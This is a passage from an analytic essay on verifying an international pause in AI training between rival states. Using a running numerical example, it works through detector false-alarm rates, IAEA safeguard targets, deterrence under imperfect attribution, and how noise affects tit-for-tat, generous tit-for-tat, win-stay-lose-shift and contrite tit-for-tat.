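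A could bring the total down to 1% by tightening every indicator to a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. But an indicator as good as the imaginary detector would then catch only 10% of the violations that show up in that indicator alone. If a violation would show up in several indicators, it works better to combine their readings before applying a threshold. If the same innocent cause can set off several indicators, false alarms become rarer but come in groups.

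### Weighing the two mistakes

A 43% chance of guilt may or may not be enough to act on. That depends on how much each mistake would cost. Call the probability of guilt p. Let W be the cost of wrongful retaliation, meaning what A loses by retaliating against a partner that complied, compared with leaving it alone. Let I be the cost of inaction, meaning what A loses by ignoring a real violation, compared with answering it. Retaliating carries an expected cost of (1 − p)W and holding back one of pI, so A should retaliate when

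p/(1 − p) > W/I.

The odds of guilt must exceed the harm from wrongful retaliation divided by the harm from inaction. This is ordinary decision analysis, and O'Neill gives an equivalent rule with a separate value for each of the four combinations of guilt and accusation.

In the running example, W is the 1.5 per period that A loses in a mistaken race. A gets 0.6 if it ignores a real violation and 1.0 if it retaliates, so I is 0.4. (The 1.9 given earlier for a missed violation includes all the damage from B's cheating, most of which A cannot undo by racing too.) If the two mistakes last equally long, W/I is 3.75, and A should retaliate only if it is at least 79% sure of a violation. With a 2% prior, no setting of the detector produces an alarm that would make A that sure.

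The evidence a state should require changes if it fears a decisive breakout. Suppose A could call off a mistaken race after one period, but an unanswered violation would put B ahead for good. If A failed to answer a violation, it would lose 0.4 in every period from now on, which adds up to 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4 with a discount factor of 0.9.

| What A expects if it ignores a real violation | Cost of inaction | Chance of guilt needed | Alarms strong enough |
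|---|---|---|---|
| It falls behind for as long as a mistaken race would last | 0.4 per period | 79% | None |
| B stays ahead permanently | 4 | 27% | Strict |
| It suffers a loss ten times as large as a mistaken race | 15 | 9% | Strict, middle and (barely) lax |

If A estimated the loss at more than about 74, the 2% prior alone would be enough for A to resume training without waiting for an alarm. A government that feared so large a loss seems to have little reason to sign the agreement.

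The middle row holds only if A can stop a mistaken race. If the race would also last for ever, W rises to 15 and A again needs to be 79% sure. So believing that a breakout would be permanent does not by itself justify a low threshold. A must also believe that it could undo a wrongful retaliation, and officials frightened of a breakout may not examine that second belief carefully.

### The targets that nuclear inspectors use

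The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had to choose error rates for a real verification system. The agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements. Every measurement has some error, so a small discrepancy does not prove that material is missing. The agency's statisticians have to decide how large a discrepancy must be before anyone investigates it.

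In its safeguards glossary (2022 edition), the IAEA says that it generally sets the false alarm probability at a small value and gives 1% as the example. Its reason is practical, since staff have to investigate every anomaly. For detection, it describes three common levels of 20%, 50% and 90%. Inspectors use them to decide how many items to check, with the formula

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of items in store, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and D is the number of items a state would have to tamper with. Take a store of 100 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb, so a diverter would have to empty four containers. Inspectors need to check 44 of them for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, 16 for a 50% chance, and six for a 20% chance. The real detection rate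 can be lower, because an inspector may pick an emptied container and fail to notice.

For an AI detector to combine the 1% false alarm rate with 90% detection, its two averages would have to be about 3.6 standard deviations apart. The imaginary detector's averages are only 2 standard deviations apart.

The IAEA's detection and false alarm goals have less authority than they might seem to. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts that an advisory group proposed the original goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, and the agency accepted them as such. Cochran's own complaint was that the agency at the time aimed to detect the diversion of plutonium metal within a month, even though it estimated that a state could turn the metal into weapon components in seven to ten days.

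Under nuclear safeguards, an anomaly only starts an investigation. A state that resumed training whenever a test with a 1% false alarm rate came up positive would be using the IAEA's threshold to trigger a much more drastic step. An AI agreement would also need a counterpart to the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium, perhaps an amount of computing, to define what inspectors should have a 90% chance of detecting.

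### When the inspected side responds

The calculations so far hold B's chance of cheating at 2% whatever A does. But B knows that A is watching. Suppose cheating would gain B 0.7 for one period (3.2 − 2.5) and retaliation would cost it K, whether or not it deserved the punishment. If B complies, it expects to lose aK to false alarms. If it cheats, it gains 0.7 and expects to lose dK. It therefore complies when

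0.7 < (d − a)K.

False alarms weaken deterrence, because a state that expects punishment anyway has less to lose by cheating. The difference d − a is 0.68 at the lax setting, so the punishment K must exceed about 1.0 to deter cheating. At the middle setting the difference is 0.59 and K must exceed about 1.2. At the strict setting the difference is 0.36 and K must exceed about 1.9. The lax setting needs the mildest punishment, but under it states punish an innocent partner 16 times as often as under the strict setting.

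Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, uses a similar comparison in a model of a treaty limiting nuclear tests. If the partner would cheat unless deterred, the inspecting state does best with the threshold that causes the fewest false alarms while still deterring cheating. For the imaginary detector, with K equal to one period of racing (1.5), that threshold is about 2.03, where a is 2% and d is 49%. This calculation leaves out discounting, and the threshold that best sustains an agreement over many periods has to be calculated separately. Weissenberger warns that if A sets the threshold even slightly above the optimum, B switches from complying to cheating, so A would be wise to set it somewhat lower.

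A may not know whether B always complies, always violates, or complies only if deterred, and Weissenberger allows for all three. If B is likely enough to be deterrable, A should set the threshold to deter. Otherwise it should treat B's behaviour as fixed and weigh the probabilities, much as in the cost-ratio rule. If B would almost certainly comply anyway, A does better not to verify, because it can expect only false alarms. If we leave out the partner that always violates and assume the middle setting deters, A loses 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075 per period to false alarms, but would lose 1.9 to a deterrable partner left unwatched. A should therefore verify if it sees more than about a 4% chance that B would cheat when unwatched, and few governments would trust a rival in AI enough to put the chance lower.

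Weissenberger assumes that A can commit itself to a threshold, even though A would rather ignore the alarms once B is complying. Green and Porter's cartel members face the same difficulty. O'Neill doubts that governments can commit themselves this way unless something forces them to, so his model has the observer accuse only when accusing looks worthwhile at the time. Cheating never disappears in this model, because an observer who expected none would stop accusing.

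O'Neill was responding to Reagan administration officials who wanted verification to produce unambiguous evidence. In his main example, the observer replaces a poor test with a good one. The poor test gives a "guilty" result for 30% of violators and 20% of compliers, and the good test does so for 76% and 10%. The good test reduces the probability that the inspected side cheats from 53% to 12%. But a "guilty" result then implies only a 50% chance of a violation, the most ambiguous result possible, compared with 63% under the poor test. The observer is still better off because there is far less cheating.

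The same thing can happen with the imaginary detector. Averaging two readings raised the likelihood ratio at a 1% false alarm rate from 37 to 69. If B still cheated 2% of the time, the probability that an alarm meant B had cheated would rise from 43% to 59%. But if the better detector deterred B enough that it cheated only 0.5% of the time, that probability would fall to 26%. A's analysts would then be right to have less confidence in each alarm, even though their detector had improved.

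Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, reports the related paradox that countries will use a better verification technology less often. This is probably because a rival who fears detection cheats less, which leaves less for an inspection to find. Infrequent inspections may therefore be a sign that inspection works, though from outside they would look much like neglect.

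Better detection does not always reduce cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, a new test cuts the rate of wrong "guilty" results from 20% to 10% and catches slightly more violators (46% rather than 44%), but cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. With the old test, the observer sometimes accused even after an "innocent" result. An "innocent" result from the new test is stronger evidence of innocence, so the observer almost stops doing this, and the inspected side cheats slightly more. Wrongful accusations still fall by more than half, and both sides prefer the new test, but A would reject it if A judged detectors only by how much cheating they prevent.

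### Blaming the wrong party

When an agreement has only two parties, each at least knows whom to suspect of a violation. But several states can train advanced AI, so a forbidden training run on rented servers in a neutral country could belong to any of them. Cyberattacks are also hard to attribute. In 1998 the US Defense Department traced intrusions into its networks to Abu Dhabi and sent a strike team. It suspected Iraq, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

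Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, recount this case and model a defender who faces several possible attackers. The defender can miss a real attack, raise a false alarm or blame the wrong attacker. It gains by retaliating against the guilty party and loses by retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough of a suspect's guilt.

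Their main finding is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others attack more too. The defender suspects the more aggressive attacker more after every attack and suspects the others less, so the others face less retaliation. Russian military intelligence exploited this when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses, since North Korea was already a prime suspect.

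Suppose A knows that someone ran a forbidden training job and that only B or C could have done it. If A thought each had a 2% chance of cheating, the chance that C did it is 50%. If B's reputation worsens and A raises its estimate for B to 6%, the chance that it was C falls to 25%. The rule in the middle row of the cost table requires 27%, so A would have retaliated against C before but now would not, even though C's behaviour has not changed. A monitoring programme aimed only at the most distrusted power could therefore encourage the others to cheat. This extrapolates from Baliga and colleagues, who wrote about cyberattacks.

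In Baliga and colleagues' model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. It can weaken deterrence in O'Neill's model because the observer there sometimes accuses after an "innocent" result, which Baliga and colleagues rule out. Detecting more attacks can also weaken deterrence if the new detections are hard to attribute. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, Iran gets better at noticing Israeli attacks, but many of them look like Saudi attacks. Iran stops trusting evidence against either country and never retaliates, so both attack whenever they can. An AI agreement might face a similar problem if satellites found many more secret data centres without revealing who was using them.

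The possibility of very strong evidence can also do harm, because ordinary evidence looks weaker when the strong evidence is missing. Suppose the United States finds a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use, but detects it in just a quarter of their attacks. When an attack seems to come from North Korea and the snippet is missing, American officials wonder whether it is a false alarm. In Baliga and colleagues' example, the United States retaliates after such evidence one time in three, down from two in three, and the probability of an attack rises from 25% to 33%. Similarly, if A came to expect a whistleblower from every secret AI project, it might discount good satellite evidence whenever nobody came forward.

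The defender can deter more by committing to a policy in advance. Under the best policy, it retaliates more after some signals and possibly less after very ambiguous ones. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019), a shorter policy article, describes this policy as aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't.

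That advice assumes that the defender can retaliate against the violator alone. A can do this with sanctions on C, but if it answers C's violation by resuming its own training, it also breaks the pause with B. B, which did nothing wrong, then faces a rival that is training and has the same reason to resume that A had. In an agreement among several powers, resuming training is therefore a poor response to a violation by one of them, even when A has correctly identified the culprit.

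## How tit-for-tat breaks down after a false alarm, and what generosity repairs

Tit-for-tat owes its reputation to two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, partly out of concern about nuclear war. Szabó and Fáth recount in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that game theorists sent in fourteen programs for the first one. The programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other, 200 rounds at a time, and tit-for-tat, the simplest of them, had the highest average score. Tit-for-tat won again in the second tournament, which had more than sixty programs whose designers had studied the results of the first.

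Every program in those tournaments received accurate information about its opponent's last move. A government monitoring a rival's data centres will sometimes misread the rival's actions, and tit-for-tat works badly when that happens.

### One false alarm, period by period

Suppose A and B both follow tit-for-tat and have both kept the pause. In period 1, A's detector gives a false alarm.

| Period | A | B | Error |
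|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restrains | Restrains | A sees a breach by B that did not happen |
| 2 | Races | Restrains | |
| 3 | Restrains | Races | |
| 4 | Races | Restrains | A again sees a breach that did not happen |
| 5 | Races | Races | |
| 6 | Races | Races | |

A resumes training in period 2 because it wrongly believes B did. B, which had kept to the pause, sees A training and retaliates by training in period 3. A returns to the pause in period 3 because it saw B restrain in period 2. Without another error, they would keep alternating forever. Each would average 1.9 per period, halfway between the 3.2 from training while the other pauses and the 0.6 from pausing while the other trains, instead of the 2.5 from a mutual pause. With a discount factor of 0.9, A's payoffs from period 2 onwards would total 19.7 and B's 18.3, compared with 25 each if the pause had held.

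The second false alarm, in period 4, makes things worse. It leads A to race when it should have restrained, while B races in response to A's last move. Both keep racing, and each gets 1.0 per period, until one of them fails to notice the other's training.

A missed detection in period 4 would have had the opposite effect. If B had overlooked A's training, both would have held back in period 5, restoring the pause. Two states playing tit-for-tat can therefore recover from a false alarm only if one of them makes another mistake.

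Real governments would not alternate this neatly, since a large training run takes months to start and stop, and they may not decide at the same time. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied players who take turns to move. If both play tit-for-tat, one mistake leads them to defect on every turn, rather than every other turn, until one of them makes another mistake.

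Axelrod called this kind of mutual retaliation an echo effect. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, 2002) gives an example from the Cold War. A South Korean airliner strayed over the Soviet Union by mistake, and the Soviets shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard. Tension then rose sharply for a short time. The case fits tit-for-tat only loosely, because shooting down an airliner goes well beyond copying the other side's last move.

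### How much restraint survives

We can find how much restraint survives in the long run by following a single chain of copied moves: A's move in period 1, B's answer in period 2, A's answer to that in period 3, and so on. After restraint, the next move in the chain is racing only if there is a false alarm, which has probability a. After racing, the next move is restraint only if the other side misses the racing, which has probability m.

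Let u be the share of moves that are restraint once things have settled down. At that point the chain must switch from restraint to racing as often as it switches back, so

u × a = (1 − u) × m, which gives u = m/(a + m).

This formula is a special case of a more general one that Szabó and Fáth give for players who react only to the other player's last move. The table applies it to the imaginary detector.

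| Setting | a | m | Restraint by each state | Both restrain at once | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 16% | 16% | 50% | 25% | 1.83 |
| Middle | 5% | 36% | 88% | 77% | 2.35 |
| Strict | 1% | 63% | 98% | 97% | 2.48 |

The lax setting is a disaster. Neither government ever wants to break the deal, yet each spends half its time racing.

The share of time each state spends racing depends on the ratio of the two error rates, a and m, not their size. If both were one in ten thousand, each state would still end up racing half the time. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, concluded that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise, the game theorist's word for such random errors.

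This is less alarming when errors are rare, because the damage builds slowly. With quarterly reviews and an error rate of one in ten thousand, the share of restraint would take about 870 years to fall from 100% to 75%, halfway to its long-run level of 50%, and no agreement on AI needs to last that long. But the imaginary detector makes far more errors, so at every setting the states would come close to the long-run figures within two years.

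If neither state ever misses a violation, m is zero and the long-run share of restraint is also zero, because the first false alarm starts a round of retaliation that never ends. A better detector can therefore make tit-for-tat perform worse. If A averages two independent readings and keeps the false alarm rate at 1%, it misses 31% of violations instead of 63%. If both states do this, each spends 3.1% of its time racing instead of 1.6%, because each notices more of the other's retaliation.

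This matters because the table assumes that A has to detect B's retaliation the way it would detect secret cheating. Governments usually retaliate openly, because they want the other side to know. If A announced that it was resuming training, B would almost certainly notice. For open retaliation m is therefore close to zero, so tit-for-tat would eventually lead both states into a permanent race at all three settings, and the 98% in the table could not be achieved.

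### Letting some alarms pass

Generous tit-for-tat is the obvious repair. A state that follows it lets an apparent violation pass with probability g and answers it otherwise. Restraint now turns into racing only if there is a false alarm and the observer does not forgive it, which has probability a(1 − g). Racing turns into restraint if the observer misses it, or sees it and forgives it, which has probability m + (1 − m)g. The same balancing argument gives

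u = [m + (1 − m)g] / [m + (1 − m)g + a(1 − g)].

A little generosity greatly increases restraint when errors are rare. Axelrod suggested cooperating 10% of the time when tit-for-tat would not, according to Van Lange and colleagues. If a and m are both one in a thousand, a g of 10% raises the long-run share of restraint from 50% to 99%. States no longer need a lucky oversight to end a round of retaliation, because one of them will forgive within a few years at most.

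Forgiving 10% of the time helps much less when errors are common. At the lax setting, it raises restraint from 50% to only 63%, because a new false alarm tends to arrive soon after the last round of retaliation ends. A state at that setting would need to be far more forgiving, and its partner might start to take advantage.

### How generous a state can afford to be

Suppose observation is perfect. If B cheats once, it gains T − R, or 0.7. In the next period A retaliates with probability 1 − g. Retaliation lowers B's payoff by R − S, or 1.9, because B is restraining again while A races. (The previous section put the loss from one period of punishment at 1.5 because it assumed that both sides raced.) A patient B will not cheat as long as (1 − g) × 1.9 is at least 0.7.

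B could also race for ever. It would then get 3.2 whenever A forgave it and 1.0 whenever A didn't. If g is at most (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 0.68, this is no better for B than keeping the pause.

A has to satisfy both conditions, so its generosity can go up to the smaller of

1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

For the payoffs used here, these are 0.63 and 0.68, so the cap is 0.63. Szabó and Fáth credit the formula to Molander and say it gives the best level of generosity when noise is very weak. More forgiveness speeds recovery from errors, so the best level is the highest one that doesn't invite cheating.

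The same number appears in simulations of evolving strategies. In 1992 the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated a population of 100 randomly chosen strategies, in which higher-scoring ones became more common in the next generation. Szabó and Fáth describe a version with 225 strategies, each defined by how often it cooperates after the other side cooperates and how often after the other side defects. Defectors took over first by exploiting trusting players. Once those players were gone, defectors earned very little, and a small surviving group close to tit-for-tat replaced them. More forgiving strategies then replaced tit-for-tat, one after another, ignoring 8% of defections, then 15%, 22%, 29% and 36%. The process stopped near one third, the cap for the payoffs they used.

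This shows that generosity can succeed without anybody designing it. It is weaker evidence about two nuclear powers, because they won't have hundreds of generations to discover how generous to be.

### Noise lowers the cap

With an imperfect detector, cheating raises the chance of an alarm only from a to d. The condition for a patient B, when both states restrain nearly all the time, becomes

(1 − g)(d − a)(R − S) ≥ T − R.

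The next table applies this condition to the detector's error rates. The figures are illustrative calculations for the running example and do not come from Molander or from Nowak and Sigmund.

| Setting | d − a | Highest g that still deters | Restraint with g = 0 | Restraint at the highest g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 0.68 | 0.46 | 50% | 86% |
| Middle | 0.59 | 0.37 | 88% | 95% |
| Strict | 0.36 | None | 98% | Not available |

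Generosity rescues the lax setting, where it takes restraint from half the time to 86%. At the middle setting there is less to repair.

At the strict setting, even plain tit-for-tat narrowly fails to deter cheating. B gains 0.7 by cheating once and loses 0.36 × 1.9, or 0.69, in expected retaliation. The 98% figure assumes that both states keep following tit-for-tat, even though each would do slightly better by cheating now and then. *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation*, a more general analysis of noisy tournaments, also finds a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit.

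Governments that discount the future have to be stricter still. With δ = 0.9, the caps fall to about 0.40 at the lax setting and 0.30 at the middle one. The condition is a little too strict at the lax setting, though, because it ignores periods when the other side is already racing and cheating gains less. Including those periods would raise the patient state's cap there from 0.46 to about 0.50. These estimates are too rough for treaty negotiators to set a cap to two decimal places.

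A state can also gain by being generous when its partner is not. Suppose that at the lax setting A adopts a g of 0.46 while B sticks to plain tit-for-tat. A then restrains 81% of the time and B 71%. A's average payoff rises from 1.83 to 2.07, and B's rises to 2.32. A's domestic critics would certainly point out that B gains more, but A is still better off than when it retaliated after every alarm.

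### Forgiving at random or raising the threshold

A government would probably not decide by lottery whether to forgive a suspected treaty violation. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, note that such random rules are not popular in public policy. Random forgiveness also ignores the size of the reading, so it is as likely to excuse a reading of 4 as a reading of 1.1.

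Instead of forgiving alarms at random, A could ignore the weakest ones by raising its threshold. This removes false alarms faster than true ones, whereas forgiving 46% of alarms at random reduces a and d in the same proportion and leaves the likelihood ratio at the lax setting at 5.3. In the running example, with a threshold of 2.30, just below the strict setting, plain tit-for-tat would deter a patient B, and both states would restrain about 98% of the time, compared with 95% under generosity at the middle setting. With δ = 0.9, the threshold must fall to about 2.19, but restraint stays close to 98%.

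Dropping generosity altogether and relying on a well-set threshold has two problems. First, as Weissenberger warned, B starts to cheat if A sets the threshold even slightly too high. Second, it depends on retaliation sometimes going unnoticed. At a threshold of 2.30, each state misses 62% of the other's racing, and those oversights end the quarrels. If A retaliates publicly, B will notice, and plain tit-for-tat leads to a permanent race after the first false alarm, however rare false alarms are.

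Generosity still works when retaliation is public. If m is zero for retaliation, the share of restraint is g/[g + a(1 − g)], or 92% for the middle setting with g = 0.37. A well-chosen threshold reduces the number of accidental quarrels, and generosity ends those that still occur. A government could therefore use a high threshold for the first accusation and be forgiving about the other side's reply.

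### Waiting for a second alarm

A state that wants to forgive without doing so at random could play tit-for-two-tats, which means retaliating only after two apparent violations in a row. If errors in consecutive reviews are independent, mistaken retaliation becomes very rare. At the middle setting, the average wait for two false alarms in a row is about 105 years, compared with five years for one. Even at the lax setting, the wait rises from 19 months to more than 11 years. A single period of mistaken retaliation doesn't start an echo either, because the other side also waits for a second offence.

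The drawback is slower detection. At the middle setting, a state that cheats continuously would face retaliation after about four reviews on average, or one year, rather than after one or two reviews.

The assumption that false alarms are independent is also doubtful for AI, because one innocent cause, such as a large chip order or an outdated software declaration, can set off alarms in several reviews in a row.

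A rival that knows the rule can exploit it more directly. Suppose B cheats in every other period. With perfect observation, A never sees two violations in a row, so it never retaliates. B averages 2.85, more than the 2.5 it would get from honest restraint, and A averages 1.55. Noise offers A little protection, because A would retaliate only if it caught B in one period and had a false alarm in the period just before or after. At the middle setting, that would happen in only about 3% of consecutive pairs of reviews.

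Yi and colleagues found that tit-for-two-tats can also lose to a player who isn't trying to exploit anybody. The two can fall into a repeating four-round cycle in which the tit-for-two-tats player cooperates twice and then defects twice, while the other defects three times and cooperates once. With the running example's payoffs, the tit-for-two-tats player averages 1.35 and the other averages 2.0. Both would have done better by keeping the pause.

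The rule can be exploited because it is predictable, and generous tit-for-tat avoids this by being random. A government could get some of the same benefit by keeping its exact rule secret, but a rival that doesn't know when retaliation will come may also not realize that it can be forgiven. People still seem drawn to some patience. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber found that successful players in noisy laboratory games did not retaliate for a first defection.

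### Changing course after a bad result

The other player in that four-round cycle was following win-stay-lose-shift. A player using this rule repeats its last move if the result was good and changes it if the result was bad. In the running example, 3.2 and 2.5 count as good, and 1.0 and 0.6 as bad.

Two states that follow the rule recover from a false alarm after two periods. A wrongly thinks B has broken the pause, treats that as a bad result and switches to racing. B, which restrained while A raced, also gets a bad result and switches to racing. Both are now racing, which is a bad result for each, so both return to the pause.

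The recovery depends on each state seeing what the other did. If A is racing and fails to notice that B is racing too, A believes it is winning and keeps racing. Missed detections therefore hurt these players, although they helped tit-for-tat players make peace. The long-run share of restraint for the imaginary detector is as follows.

| Setting | Tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat at its cap | Win-stay-lose-shift |
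|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 50% | 86% | 66% |
| Middle | 88% | 95% | 75% |
| Strict | 98% (does not deter) | Not available | 82% |

Win-stay-lose-shift beats plain tit-for-tat only at the lax setting, where detection is best. Generous tit-for-tat does better than both wherever it is available.

A state that always races can also exploit win-stay-lose-shift. After each period of mutual racing, the state following the rule tries restraint, gets 0.6, and returns to racing, so it restrains half the time. The constant racer averages 2.1 and the other state 0.8, which is less than the other state would get by always racing too. At the lax setting, two states that both follow the rule average only 2.03 each, so either would gain by abandoning the pause and racing all the time.

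These numbers don't settle whether generosity or win-stay-lose-shift does better in general. Yi and colleagues report that win-stay-lose-shift overwhelms generous tit-for-tat in evolutionary simulations. But in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) identified a broader family of generous strategies that forgive defectors and still come to dominate evolving populations. Under some conditions, these strategies outperform win-stay-lose-shift.

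Win-stay-lose-shift recovers quickly only if both players decide at the same time. In the turn-taking game of Zagorsky and colleagues, it could correct mistakes no better than tit-for-tat. Two governments would probably review each other on different schedules, so I would not want a treaty to rely on this rule.

### Tournaments and simulations with noise

Once researchers added errors to Axelrod's tournament, tit-for-tat stopped winning. In *When in Doubt*, Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a computer tournament of the noisy prisoner's dilemma to look for strategies that could cope with errors. Tit-for-tat performed rather poorly. The strategies that did well were generous, meaning that they cooperated more than their partners did.

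A tournament's result depends on which strategies enter, a point Van Lange and colleagues make about simulations in general. If most entrants are variants of reciprocity, generosity will look safer than it would among strategies that cheat persistently. Bendor and colleagues' finding is still useful because it agrees with the long-run formula, which makes no assumption about the set of competing strategies.

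Signorino (1996), in *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, separated two directions of error, with international security and trade in mind. Negative noise makes behaviour look or turn out worse than intended, as a false alarm does, and positive noise makes it look or turn out better, as a missed detection does. In the simulations, negative noise pushed easily provoked strategies into out-of-step retaliation or permanent defection, and generosity softened the effect. Positive noise could bring forgiving strategies out of those conflicts, but it also exposed them to exploitation. The formula m/(a + m) has the same pattern, with a corresponding to negative noise and m to positive noise. Contrite tit-for-tat, in which the side at fault for an accident accepts its punishment, was one of the best performers overall.

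Zagorsky and colleagues give the clearest numbers. They took all 26 strategies that a simple two-state machine can follow and ran every pairing for 100 rounds, with a 5% chance of error on each move. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and the other player gained 3, so 100 rounds of flawless cooperation would have earned each player 200 points.

| Pairing | Score of the first player | Score of the second player |
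|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat against itself | 104.5 | 104.5 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift against itself | 106.5 | 106.5 |
| Forgiver against itself | 174.8 | 174.8 |
| Constant defector against Forgiver | 148.4 | −36.1 |
| Constant defector against win-stay-lose-shift | 144.9 | −35.0 |

Tit-for-tat earned about half of the possible 200, as the formula predicts when errors are equally likely in both directions. A strategy called Forgiver defects once after a defection, then offers cooperation again regardless of what the other side did in the meantime. It recovers from an accident in three rounds. A constant defector takes a lot from Forgiver but still earns less than a Forgiver playing another Forgiver, so constant defection isn't worthwhile.

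When successful strategies were allowed to spread from 10,000 random starting mixtures, the population settled in 77% of cases into a cooperative mixture that was 83% Forgiver. When the benefit of cooperation fell from 3 to 2, that happened in only 33% of cases, and grim trigger won in more than half. So forgiveness succeeds only if cooperation is valuable enough. For AI, the value of cooperation depends on how much safer each government thinks a pause is than a race, and the two governments may disagree.

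*The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves that two suitably generous players can settle only into mutual cooperation, which explains why generosity is so effective at ending quarrels. Players using tit-for-tat or grim trigger can also get stuck in other states.

### Conflicts that end because both sides suspect an accident

A government might also stop retaliating because it realizes that the conflict could have started by mistake. Acemoglu and Wolitzky model this reasoning with players who remember only the most recent encounter, so they know that the two sides are in conflict but not how it began. A new administration that inherits a race may be in much the same position.

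If the other side looks aggressive after only one opportunity for error, the likely explanations are a false alarm or real hostility. After many periods in which any one error would have started a lasting conflict, it is very likely that an error has occurred, so being in conflict is little evidence of the other side's character. At some point a player who prefers peace tries it, whatever it last saw. If the other side is also peaceful and reads the gesture correctly, the conflict ends.

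In the running example, suppose A starts out believing there is a 2% chance that B is a bad type, meaning one that is always aggressive, and the false alarm rate is 5%. If A sees aggression after a single opportunity for error, it puts the chance that B is bad at 29%. After four opportunities the chance is just under 10%, and after twenty it is 3%. If A is willing to try peace once the chance falls below 10% (an invented threshold), the two sides start over every four periods and spend about 12% of their time in conflict.

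If better sensors cut false alarms to 1%, A's first estimate rises to 67% and takes 21 periods, more than five years, to fall below 10%. The share of time in conflict falls only to about 10%, and it never drops below about 9.5%, however rare the errors become.

Halving A's initial suspicion reduces conflict more than cutting the error rate by four fifths. If the suspicion were 1% instead of 2%, with false alarms still at 5%, A would try peace every two periods, and conflict would take up about 7% of the time. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that conflict disappears only if mistrust and misperception both shrink towards zero.

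Acemoglu and Wolitzky illustrate their model with Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought civil wars in 1851 and 1854 and then on and off until 1902. After about four decades of relative calm, the murder of the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán in 1948 set off riots in Bogotá. Conservatives read the riots as a Liberal move against them, and a long civil war followed. Hardliners such as the Conservative Laureano Gómez engineered the power-sharing agreement that ended it in 1957. Acemoglu and Wolitzky take this as a sign that the two sides had not simply become more moderate. The case fits their model but does not test it, since the timing of those wars is easy to explain in other ways.

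In this model, the players know the date and can count the opportunities for error, so fresh starts come at regular intervals. In a variant where they can't, peace offers still come, but irregularly.

A leader can also break the cycle early with a gesture that the other side is unlikely to misread. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the example of Nelson Mandela, who at the 1995 World Cup wore the jersey of the South African rugby team, which until then had been associated with apartheid. During a pause in AI training, a leader might similarly switch off a large data centre while the other side's inspectors are in the building.

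## Contrite tit-for-tat: accepting punishment for an accidental breach

A quarrel can end when the injured side generously lets an offence pass, or when the side that caused it accepts its punishment and doesn't hit back. In 1986 the economist Robert Sugden worked out a rule of the second kind, which game theorists now call contrite tit-for-tat. It quickly restores cooperation after an implementation error, such as a laboratory overrunning a training cap by mistake, but not after a false alarm unless both sides share a record of who broke the rules.

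### Good and bad standing

*Co-operation and limited rationality*, a text from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), explains that Sugden's rule gives each player a standing. Both players start in good standing. A player loses it by racing when the rule called for restraint, and regains it by restraining for one period. A player should race only when it is in good standing and the other is not, and otherwise restrain. A player that races to punish an offender keeps its good standing, so the offender has no grounds for retaliating.

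Suppose a laboratory in B breaks the pause by accident in period 1, and both governments can see that it did.

| Period | A | B | Standing afterwards | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restrains | Races by accident | A good, B bad | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 2 | Races | Restrains | Both good | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Restrains | Restrains | Both good | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Under plain tit-for-tat, B would have raced in period 3 because A raced in period 2, and the two would have kept alternating. Here both sides return to the pause after one punishment. Each side earns 3.8 over the first two periods instead of 5.0.

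B has a good reason to accept the punishment. If it raced in period 2 as well, it would get 1.0 instead of 0.6, but it would still be in bad standing and would have to accept the punishment in period 3. It would gain 0.4 in period 2 and lose 1.9 in period 3, which would leave any government with a discount factor above about 0.21 worse off. A has a reason to punish, because it gets 3.2 rather than 2.5 by racing while B restrains.

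The punishment also partly compensates A. B's breach lowered A's payoff by 1.9, and A regains 0.7 by racing alone for a period. Sugden described stricter versions in which the offender must hold back for two, three or more periods. According to FAO, Sugden regarded the length as a matter of convention, within limits. The punishment must be long enough to deter deliberate breaches, but if it is too long, the offender will give up its standing and race for good. In the running example, a government with δ = 0.9 would accept up to 14 periods of punishment, while one with δ = 0.5 would accept only two.

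Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that occasional mistakes can make a rule evolutionarily stable, meaning that no other rule can spread among players who all follow it. When players sometimes err, a rule can be stable if following it is the best response to others who follow it after every possible history, including histories that only a mistake could produce. A modified tit-for-tat meets this condition, but racing in every period does too, so the proof doesn't show that restraint will prevail.

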